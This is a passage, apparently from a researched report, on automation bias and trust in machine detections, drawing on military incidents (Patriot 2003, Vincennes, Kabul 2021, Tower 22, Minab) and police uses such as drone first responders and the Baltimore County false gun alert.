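US forces then used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. This is strong evidence that commanders relied on the system, because they chose to use it when the strikes were real, but it is weak evidence that they trusted any particular detection. A staff officer may use Maven all day to see where his own units are and still distrust its label on a truck. He would have some reason to, because in 2024 Maven recognised tanks much less reliably than soldiers did. Its use in Iran also does not show how many targets came from drone video, which by then was one of several sources.

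### Less time to look

At the start of the war in Ukraine, about 20 minutes could pass between finding an object and attacking it. Some stages now take less than two minutes and occasionally a few seconds, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting.

Attacking soon after a drone detects a target makes a hit more likely and can also be safer for bystanders. A truck moving at 60 km/h travels 2 km in two minutes and 20 km in 20 minutes. The older the detection, the more likely it is that the truck has left and somebody else is in its place.

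Some checks still take as long as they did before. Someone has to turn the camera back, ask whether a friendly patrol is nearby, or wait for a man beside a truck to turn round. If these steps take three minutes, an operator with 20 minutes can easily complete them, but one with two minutes cannot. A unit that wants both speed and checks has to decide in advance which checks it will never skip, because the operator won't have time to decide during an attack.

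Volume works through simple arithmetic:

Time to check one report = number of people checking × time available ÷ number of reports

The ministry's undated article *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* reports 12,000 automatic detections a week. Spread evenly, that is about one every 50 seconds. Many units share the work, so operators have plenty of time at this average rate, but they can run short when detections arrive together. If an assault produces 40 reports in ten minutes on one operator's screen, the operator has 15 seconds for each and no time to check the parts of the picture the software has not marked. If the unit then lowers the alarm threshold for fear of missing something, reports increase and the operator has even less time for each.

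The same formula applies to the 20 staff and the 2,000. If both groups handled the same number of targets in the same time, the smaller group spent a hundredth as much staff time on each target. Much of the difference may have been time spent retyping coordinates and passing messages, which can be cut without harm. Some may have been spent on second opinions. The comparison doesn't show how much time went to each, so an army that plans to cut staff because of it should first find out which staff checked the targets.

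Software that speeds up searching could leave analysts more time for checking. Suppose Clarity marks 60 objects in a set of photographs and saves an analyst five and a half hours. The analyst could spend a full minute checking each object and still get the report to the commander four and a half hours earlier. Whether units use the time this way depends on what their commanders reward. Danylo Tsvok, who leads the Ukrainian ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that the advantage in modern war goes to whoever decides faster.

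A shortage of soldiers adds to the pressure. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reports that Ukrainian front-line units are often at 50% to 60% of full strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 km of front. Such a unit has few people to watch video and nobody to send for a closer look. It will rely on detection software that a fully staffed unit might reasonably reject, because the alternative is often to leave the ground unwatched.

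### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The UN and Iranian officials say it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 (Livingstone, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International analyzed satellite pictures and found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

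Because Maven was in use and the attack came so early in the war, many people have asked whether AI chose the school. The known facts do not show whether software or a person put the building on a target list, whether Maven displayed it, or whether anyone checked the target against a recent picture before the launch. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but he was comparing it with his own experience, and his comment is not evidence of how this target was chosen.

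The history of the wall suggests that somebody may have relied on an old record in which the building still belonged to the base. Nothing in these facts suggests that a drone mistook a school for something else, and a Tomahawk normally flies to a location that planners have already selected. If the record was out of date, even the most accurate detector would not have helped, because it would correctly have reported a building. It would have helped to ask who was using the building now, but people can easily skip that kind of question when operations move fast, whether or not AI is involved.

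### Reluctance in surveys

Other evidence suggests that soldiers are slow to depend on uncrewed machines. *Why Don't Troops Trust Drones: The "Warm Fuzzy" Problem*, a 2017 Foreign Affairs article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, draws on their study of people who direct air attacks from the ground, such as joint terminal attack controllers. These soldiers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when troops were under fire. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, notes in a summary for the Modern War Institute that others, especially drone operators, contested the findings.

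The operators have a stake, but so do the controllers, who would suffer the consequences of a bad choice of aircraft. The drones of that period had human pilots who sat elsewhere, so the "warm fuzzy" feeling was about having a pilot overhead who shares some of the danger. It isn't evidence of how controllers judge detection software. A controller might distrust a remote crew but welcome a program that marks gunmen for the crew of a jet.

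In October 2023, Lushenko studied trust in AI directly by surveying nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where the US military's future generals and admirals study. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a war against a major power and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. Lushenko varied nine features of the system independently and at random, including its purpose, error rate and oversight, so that he could estimate how much each one affected the officers' trust.

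The officers trusted a system more if it gathered intelligence than if it killed, if a human supervised it, and if it rarely misidentified targets. They also gave weight to civilian deaths, the protection of their own troops and the success of the mission. They preferred systems whose use complied with international law, even when they read that China or Russia was adopting similar technology. The survey collected more than 800 ratings from fewer than 100 people, and Lushenko notes that the sample doesn't represent the US military.

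One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems without a human to hold accountable. He could have meant accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, or precision, the share of alarms that are true. The detector in the market-town example roughly meets the 95% threshold for accuracy but falls far short of it for precision. For 95% of its alarms to be true, slightly more than half of the people it scans would have to be armed.

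In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the machines more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate machines, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. Possible reasons are that the cadets are younger, that senior officers have seen more equipment fail, and that only the senior officers have had to answer for other people's mistakes.

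### Doing it by hand at Fort Carson

Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, recorded both soldiers' feelings and their behaviour at a 2020 exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado. Recording behaviour matters because a survey can't show whether an officer who marks "distrust" would leave a machine unused. The exercise used armed ground vehicles, not drones. Four of the twelve soldiers crewed two command vehicles, and the other eight were operators and gunners of the robotic ones. They trained in simulation and then on the vehicles themselves.

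The soldiers who worked the robotic vehicles rated them from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| The robotic vehicle is | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Safe | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Trustworthy | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Capable of acting autonomously | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Even with substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to start using the new functions. Three of the four robotic-vehicle crews still scored at least 600 of 700 points in live firing. The fourth, which had the least experience, scored 299 because it was slow to find and hit its targets.

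The distrust was probably reasonable. The vehicles were early prototypes, displays failed, and a safety limit kept them slow when they drove themselves, so driving by hand was often better. But the gunners also gave low ratings to the self-driving, which they did not use, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators' opinion influenced them. In a platoon with one drone operator, everyone else's trust in detection software could similarly depend on what the operator says about it.

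### Words and behaviour compared

At Fort Carson, low trust went with little use. In Ukraine, operators also list the software's faults, yet AI-guided strikes have multiplied. The difference is mainly in the alternatives, because stated trust predicts behaviour best when people have a real choice. An American soldier on a training range could take the controls and do well, but a Ukrainian pilot whose link is about to fail must accept guidance or lose the drone. He may therefore use the module on every flight and still think poorly of it. Likewise, the controllers who preferred crewed aircraft would presumably have accepted a drone if no jet was coming.

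The senior officers' distinction between gathering intelligence and killing is also harder to maintain in practice than in a survey. Frontliner's *AI soldier* describes the Ukrainian surveillance drone Saker Scout, which detects a target and passes the data to an attack drone. If the strike follows within two minutes, a false alarm from the Saker Scout can do nearly as much harm as one from an armed drone, so its lack of a weapon is a poor reason for an officer to trust it more.

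The future officers in Lushenko's survey said they would accept a less accurate machine, while the West Point cadets in the aircraft test followed wrong advice less often than the public did. These findings are compatible, because different cadets answered different questions, and someone willing to work with an imperfect machine may still correct it.

Evidence is lacking on how well Ukrainian operators do the double-checking that Volkov describes. An army could record how often operators reject a box and later establish what was there for a sample of boxes. If ten boxes in a hundred surround a puddle and operators reject only two, they are catching at most a fifth of the false alarms, however careful they say they are. If they reject 30, at least two thirds of those contain real vehicles, and operators are letting enemy vehicles go because they distrust the detections.

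## Four military incidents of misread sensors

Reports from Ukraine rarely establish what was in front of the camera. After a disaster, investigators can often compare what the sensors showed, what people believed and what was there. They have done so for two friendly aircraft that American Patriot missiles destroyed in 2003, an airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988, a drone strike on an aid worker in Kabul in 2021, and a drone attack on an American base in Jordan in 2024. In Kabul people misread drone video, and in the other cases they misread or overlooked radar and identification signals. None is known to have involved software that marks threats in a drone's pictures.

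Armed forces mostly hold inquiries when people have died, not when a crew rightly accepted or ignored an alarm. Some inquiries also stay secret. In August 2026, Senator Baldwin's office was still demanding the release of an inquiry into an Iranian drone strike that had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait five months earlier. Cases selected by their bad outcomes can show how errors happen, but not how often they happen or whether soldiers more often trust machines too much or too little.

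### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks flying objects by radar and classifies them by computer. An operator must approve firing in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, soldiers at a Patriot battery in Kuwait were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them, but the object was a British Tornado returning to base. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the soldiers queried the object with their equipment for telling friend from foe and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired, killing both airmen.

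The British board found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado beginning its descent met those criteria. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

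The missing reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. The computer had already used it as one sign of a hostile missile, so a soldier who took the silence as confirmation of the symbol was counting the same fact twice. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that gave the airmen no warning. The battery also had not loaded a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, so it could not try that one. The board thought this might be because the battery had no direct link to its headquarters while its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

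American investigators attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed identification equipment, according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The longer British list of causes is more useful to anyone designing such a system, because a design has to allow for equipment failures. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that this type of equipment had already performed poorly in many exercises.

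After the Tornado was lost, units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until somebody had checked again. But on 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq, killing the pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The agreement made all three crews "increasingly confident", although two radars of the same type, running similar software, can easily make the same error.

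Accounts differ on whether anyone then decided to fire. According to the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the officer in charge only gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending to prepare for an attack. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley also attributes the false missile track to radar interference. He had warned the Army against automatic mode since 1992, so he has reason to emphasise it, but the Defense Science Board independently criticised the "largely automatic" operation.

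A rule requiring human approval might not have saved the aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong classification.

The Defense Science Board's figures also show how the base rate affects such a system. During the 30-day campaign, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their 11 engagements were mistakes. Yet coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, and the crews shot at only about one in 20,000. The board estimated that some 60 batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable error was likely to occur somewhere. Two mistakes in one war are too few to predict the error rate in another.

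### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus carrying about 290 people took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the plane from take-off. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) uses the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what followed. The tapes show the plane climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code.

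According to the inquiry, Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and its radar operators could not judge an object's size. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, however, write that the system identified the aircraft as civilian. A sailor had given the aircraft the routine label "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast, so the crew needed evidence that it was harmless, but the system had no display that would show this conclusively.

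A separate instrument then briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but the instrument didn't follow it and kept querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship. The operator mistakenly matched this real signal to the airliner.

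From then on, several members of the crew were convinced that an F-14 was approaching. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable involved two time zones and the airliner was late. The ship broadcast repeated radio warnings. The airliner's pilot probably wasn't listening for them, but the crew treated his silence as suspicious. One officer jumped up and suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

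In the last minute or so, the sailor responsible for air reports kept announcing that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. The captain's adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the screen in front of him, and later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain had known about the possible threat for less than four minutes, and was watching the gunboats on his main display. He had planned to shoot when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held his fire until it was about 10 away. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet and killed everyone on board.

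Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The inquiry also considered the simpler possibility that he read out distances and others took them for altitudes, or that he confused the two himself. At 12 miles, the aircraft was at about 12,400 feet, so a correct countdown of miles ("twelve, eleven, ten") could have sounded like a descent in thousands of feet.

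Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. The general who first reviewed the inquiry thought it might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted it, since an attacker could also have been climbing and the captain had other reasons to fire. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat. The comparison is only partial, because the aircraft wasn't flying towards his ship and he wasn't in the middle of a gun battle.

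The crew trusted one misleading instrument and each other, and under pressure they stopped reading the data that would have shown their mistake. That data was easier to overlook because the large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude. Nothing suggests that the crew doubted their radar, so it would be wrong to call this algorithm aversion. The investigators recommended adding altitude to the large screens and finding a way to make the identification instrument follow the selected aircraft.

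Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet before or at the moment of firing. The investigators traced one such memory to 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling through that height. Without the tapes, they might have believed the witnesses. Armies that learn about their drones mainly by interviewing operators should expect similar mistakes in their accounts.

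### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The video showed him picking up and dropping off colleagues, stopping at several buildings and loading containers into the car. The sensors worked, nobody misread a number, and no automatic classifier is known to have contributed to the strike that followed.

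Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Corolla. The people watching the video thought Ahmadi had stopped at an Islamic State hideout and was carrying explosives. Reporters for *The New York Times* later found that he had been carrying water.

The Americans fired a missile at the car as Ahmadi arrived at his home. They killed him and nine others, seven of them children. Officials at first cited a second explosion as evidence that the car had carried a bomb, but acknowledged the mistake on 17 September.

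Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, led the inquiry and presented its conclusions that November. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. A child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer would have noticed only by looking for one. He recommended giving somebody the job of challenging the team's conclusions, and reviewing how teams check for civilians before a strike.

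Bayes' rule shows why eight hours of video could be very weak evidence that the team was following the right car. White Corollas are common in Kabul. If 1,000 were on the roads and one belonged to an attacker, the chance of having found the right one by its make and colour was one in 1,000. Each later observation should have raised that chance only if an attacker was more likely than an aid worker to do the same thing. Both make several stops, carry passengers and load heavy containers. For most of what the drones filmed, the likelihood ratio was probably not far above 1, so the team became more confident as it watched without gaining much evidence that it had the right car.

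### Tower 22, 2024

Shortly after 5:30 a.m. on 28 January 2024, a screen at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The base's radars could not classify objects as drones. About four minutes later, an attack drone hit the living quarters, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 70 people.

The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two anonymous officials. They said nobody tried to shoot down the attacking drone because an American drone was returning to the base at the same time.

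The Army's later inquiry reached a different conclusion. In a report obtained by The Washington Post (2025), investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The night crew were using their camera to follow the American drone as it landed. Crew members said they never saw the attacker on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. The friendly drone apparently contributed by distracting the crew, not because anyone mistook the attacker for it. The Army withheld over half of the report's more than 4,500 pages, and those pages might complicate this account.

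The distinction affects the remedy because better identification equipment helps a crew that has mistaken an enemy for a friend, but does little for a crew that never examines the object.

About 90 minutes before the attack, the base had also learned that militias had discussed striking American forces in the area. The second-in-command told the crew to "stay vigilant", which gave them no particular task. They were working 12-hour night shifts and suffering from what the investigators called "cumulative exhaustion". They were unsure of their roles, and no officer was in charge. Headquarters had refused the base both a better radar for detecting drones and a system to shoot them down.

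Nobody ordered the base to take cover, although doing so would have done little harm. Suppose that failing to shelter from a real attack is 100 times as bad as running to the bunkers for nothing. By the threshold rule described earlier, an order to take cover is then justified if there is more than about a 1% chance that the object is an attacker. But if birds had sent the base's roughly 350 people to the bunkers every night for a month, they might not have run when a real attack came.

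### What an automatic detector would change

Detection software would address some of these causes better than others.

| Cause | Where it mattered | Likely effect of an automatic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention elsewhere | *Vincennes*, Tower 22 | Lessens it, if most alarms are true |
| Expecting an attack | *Vincennes*, Kabul | Lessens it if the label contradicts the expectation, worsens it if the label seems to agree |
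| Little time | Patriot, *Vincennes*, Tower 22 | Lessens it through earlier warning, worsens it if commanders use the speed to attack sooner |
| Missing context | Patriot, *Vincennes*, Kabul | Leaves it |
| System design | Patriot, *Vincennes*, Tower 22 | Removes some faults and adds others |
| Training | Patriot, Tower 22 | Leaves it, or worsens it if soldiers learn only to trust the system |

Tower 22 is the clearest case for using detection software. Software doesn't get tired after 11 hours or stop searching one part of the sky because a friendly drone is landing in another. If the software had reported a drone approaching from the south, the crew would have had about four minutes to sound the alarm. But it would have needed to tell drones from birds well enough for the crew to keep trusting it.

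In Kabul, a detector would probably have labelled the car, the men and the containers correctly. The labels would not have shown what the men were doing, but they would have made the display look more authoritative. A detector might have helped in the last two minutes by marking a child whom nobody was looking for. But the detectors described earlier miss many people seen from the air. If the software had missed the child too, the team might have taken the unmarked courtyard as evidence that no civilians were there.

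The Patriot and Kabul errors also differ in how they recur and how they can be corrected. Any battery using the same criteria might have classified a Tornado on that descent as a missile, so one bad setting put aircraft at risk across the theatre. The Army could also correct the setting everywhere at once and test the result on recorded flights. The Kabul team made an error of interpretation that another team might not have made, but no software update can prevent the next such error. When people use a detector, both kinds of error can affect the same decision.

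A detector's main advantage over another human viewer is that its label usually doesn't depend on what the intelligence reports predicted. The people watching in Kabul had the same warnings in mind, and the sailors on the *Vincennes* heard the same voices over the same circuit, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. A detector loses its advantage if somebody lowers its alarm threshold because of the same warnings.

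Crews with more capable equipment can still run short of time. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes how the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024 after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. An earlier alarm helps only if the crew spend the extra time on a check that could prove them wrong, such as contacting the aircraft's base or looking at its altitude.

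Crews also have to practise finding out that they are wrong. After leading the *Vincennes* inquiry, Rear Admiral Fogarty proposed that some target drones in missile exercises should fly like airliners, close to simulated enemies. In a similar exercise for drone operators, the briefing could warn of a car bomb, and a role-player could then drive an ordinary car, make several stops and load it with water. The detector would mark everything correctly, and the crew would pass the exercise if they held their fire.

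## Police acting on machine warnings

Police officers usually meet a person within minutes of being warned about them. A drone that reaches the scene first can correct officers who wrongly expect a gun, or it can cause that mistake.

### Drones that arrive before officers

Some American police agencies send a drone to emergency calls ahead of their officers, a practice they call "drone as first responder". The drone waits on a roof or in a docking station, flies to the scene and streams video to an operator and to the officers on their way. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide funded by the US Justice Department, estimates that 1,700 American agencies use drones but that only several dozen use them as first responders.

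More police forces are starting drone programmes. Sery (2026), in *Sterling Heights police take emergency response to the sky*, reports that a Michigan force flew about 150 missions within weeks of launching its programme, with a coordinator controlling the drone each time. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reports that police in Oceanside added two drones after a pilot project halved their response times for the most urgent calls. British police forces have also run trials, according to Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders*.

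In Brookhaven, Georgia, an operator listens to emergency calls live, decides whether a drone would help, and asks a pilot on a roof to launch it. In Miami Beach, one person flies the drone and studies the video, while a police officer radios dispatch and the patrols to describe what it shows. So even when no software marks threats in the video, other people interpret it for the patrols.

### What the software does

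Most of the software in these programmes helps send or fly the drone. In Fairfax County, Virginia, the drone uses AI to avoid buildings and trees, according to WTOP's *‘2026 difference maker’* (2026). Fairfax County Police Department's *Real Time Crime Center Expands AI-Powered Emergency Response Capabilities* (2026) describes newer software that transcribes emergency calls as people speak and notifies staff when a call qualifies for a drone. Dispatchers still make the dispatch decisions.

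Companies advertise software that recognises weapons in drone video. In October 2025, ZeroEyes (2025) launched a kit that connects a laptop to a drone's video feed, searches it for firearms, people and vehicles, and sends alerts to a dispatch centre. The announcement does not name any police force that uses the kit or give a rate of false alarms or misses. StateScoop's *AI gun-detection firm ZeroEyes launches drone-based product* reports that the company's software for fixed cameras has raised several false alarms that led to lockdowns and police responses.

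| Function | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles in flight | In service | Fairfax County |
| Flagging emergency calls that qualify for a drone | In service | Fairfax County |
| Launching when an officer's body camera signals for backup | On trial | Miami Beach |
| Judging whether a call needs a drone and launching it | Offered by a supplier | Aerodome |
| Marking firearms, people and vehicles in drone video | Advertised | ZeroEyes |
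| Marking firearms in video from fixed cameras | In service | Baltimore County schools |

Advertisements can make it hard to tell a good camera from recognition software. Skydio says the telephoto camera on its X10, a common police drone, lets users detect objects, vehicles and humans. A person can do that by looking at a sharp picture, without automatic labels. None of the police programmes named here is known to rely on software that labels people, vehicles or weapons in a drone's video.

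Some police forces have ruled out AI for now. *Chesterfield County Police say new Drone First Responders won't be armed* (Kutner, 2026) quotes the chief of a Virginia force whose drones always have a human pilot: "AI is still a thing in question right now."

Telling a pistol from a phone would be hard for any detector. Police drones mostly fly below about 120 m. At that height, the camera in the earlier example would show a 15 cm phone as four or five pixels long and an 18 cm pistol as five or six. A lens with ten times the focal length would show them as about 46 and 55 pixels long, enough to reveal some of the shape if the hand doesn't cover it. A police drone can use such a lens more easily than a military drone searching a village, because the caller has already said where to look.

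### How doubt disappears on the way to the officer

Suppose a drone's recognition software gives the label "handgun" a score of 0.6 for an object in a man's hand. The alarm threshold is 0.5, so the operator sees a box with the word "handgun". The operator zooms in, can't be sure, and tells a colleague that the man may have a gun. The dispatcher has to choose an incident type from a list that includes "man with gun" but has no option for a dark object that might be one, so the officer hears that there is a man with a gun.

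Each person passed on roughly what they had received, but the uncertainty was lost. The officer doesn't know that the score was 0.6, that the operator was unsure, or that software was involved at all. The officer also wouldn't know that most such alarms are false in places where few people are armed.

The way a human report is classified can also affect how police respond. Gillooly (2019), who trained as an emergency call-taker, was unsure how to classify a call that mentioned a gun in a man's waistband. An experienced colleague said to hurry up and enter it as "man with gun", and seconds later the dispatcher sent seven police cars. In later research quoted by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), Gillooly found that the dispatch code affects how officers see the incident once they arrive. For calls about mental health or public assaults, officers were about 42 percentage points more likely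 to rate the incident as high priority if dispatch had done so.

In Cleveland in 2014, a caller reported someone pointing a gun at people in a park and said the gun was probably fake. The officers were not told this. One of them shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving, and the gun turned out to be a replica.

A drone gives dispatchers a chance to restore doubt about a caller's report, but only if the operator looks with an open mind. An operator who has heard the caller report a gun is already looking for one. If she then reports a gun, the officers may treat the call and her report as independent accounts, although the call influenced what she reported. It would help if she described the object before naming it, for example as something dark and phone-sized in the right hand, seen from behind.

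Corrections have to travel the same route as the warning, and they have to reach everyone who received it.

### The false gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, responded to a gun alert that reviewers had already cancelled. The alert came from a fixed security camera at Kenwood High School, not a drone. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained safety staff immediately review every alert and either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, for information only.

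| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department reviewed it and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

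Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, had finished a packet of Doritos and put it in his pocket. He told The Baltimore Banner that several officers pulled up, pointed their guns at him and shouted at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him and found the empty packet.

Three people reviewed the picture and reached the right answer within two minutes, 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. One of them worked with the police department, as did ten of the 15 people who received the alert. The correct information had therefore reached the police department before the precinct sent anyone.

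Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal had missed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach the safety staff and hearing from the police that officers had cleared the grounds.

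The principal was trying to check the alarm, as a careful person should, but doing so helped hide the cancellation. Software could prevent this by displaying "cancelled" across the picture. The precinct could also have asked whether the safety office had validated the alert, which by then had been cancelled for 11 minutes.

Accounts differ on what the software mistook for a gun. The company blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. Both the company and the school district said the system had worked as intended. That fairly describes the alert and the review, but the full procedure still led police to handcuff the student.

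The student is Black, and his family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software analyzes only objects, not race or gender. But software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about people with darker skin, and investigators would need to compare false-alarm rates between groups to find out whether this software does. The student's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which investigators could not determine by testing the software.

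The district retrained administrators and its police partners in November and reminded school police officers what to do after hours. It said it would also adopt the inspector general's recommendations, which were to review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district said principals had received training before the system went live, but the investigators could not confirm this because the district had no attendance records.

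These changes should make it less likely that somebody acts on a cancelled alert, but they don't reduce the number of false alerts. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% needed the police. In November 2025, another Omnilert alert brought police to nearby Parkville High School, where they searched and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025).

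### How a warning changes the decision to shoot

The officers at Kenwood drew their guns but did not fire. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (December 2019), Paul Taylor, a researcher and former police officer, measured how much a warning affects the decision to shoot. He tested 306 serving officers from 18 agencies in a firearms simulator. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the study's design.

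Each officer stood with a laser pistol in front of a blank screen and heard a recorded dispatch about a possible trespasser looking into the windows of a house. A third of the officers heard nothing more. Another third then heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the rest heard that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone. Taylor assigned these messages at random. The screen then showed a man facing the officer with his hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds, he quickly pulled out either a phone or a handgun and pointed it at the officer.

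| What dispatch said about the man | Officers who shot when he drew a phone | Officers who shot when he drew a gun |
|---|---|---|
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| Nothing about an object | 28% | 100% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

Each combination probably had about 50 officers, so the percentages in the middle column are uncertain, the higher ones by ten points or more. The gaps between them are too large to be due to chance. The warning more than doubled the rate of mistaken shootings, and it had no measured benefit when there was a gun, because every officer fired anyway. However, Taylor noticed that officers who had been expecting a phone fired much later when the man drew a gun, which in real life could get an officer killed.

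*Virtual Reality Law Enforcement Training Demonstration* describes a smaller experiment, with 77 volunteers at a policing conference, in which a warning made no significant difference to how they responded. Only about half of the volunteers worked in law enforcement, and all 77 were divided among four conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Taylor's later research suggests that holding the gun lower can reduce mistaken shootings even when the warning is wrong. In a similar simulation with 313 officers, those who aimed at the man mistakenly shot him 64% of the time, compared with 30% for those who held their gun at navel height. KUNM's *Low-Held Gun Can Reduce Police Officer Error, Study Shows* reports that the lower position delayed a shot by only 0.11 seconds.

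### Whether a machine's label would act differently

In Taylor's experiment, the information came from a human dispatcher. Nobody has shown that officers would respond the same way to a label from software.

A machine's label could persuade officers more than a caller's report. It can come with a picture, a box and an exact location, which make it look like an observation rather than a rumour. Officers know that callers panic and exaggerate, but they may assume that a machine does neither. In the drone game by Holbrook and colleagues, most participants deferred to a machine that answered at random.

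A machine's warning could also be less persuasive than a person's. Officers who have rushed to several false alerts may stop believing them, and the Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiments approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human officer than when it came from a machine. If the alert includes a picture, an officer can look at it and disagree with the machine's label, which is hard to do with a spoken report over the radio.

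The difference may not matter much if a dispatcher passes the label on, because officers can't discount a machine's report if they don't know it came from a machine. The officers at Kenwood were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", a description that didn't indicate it had originated with software.

### The case for sending a drone

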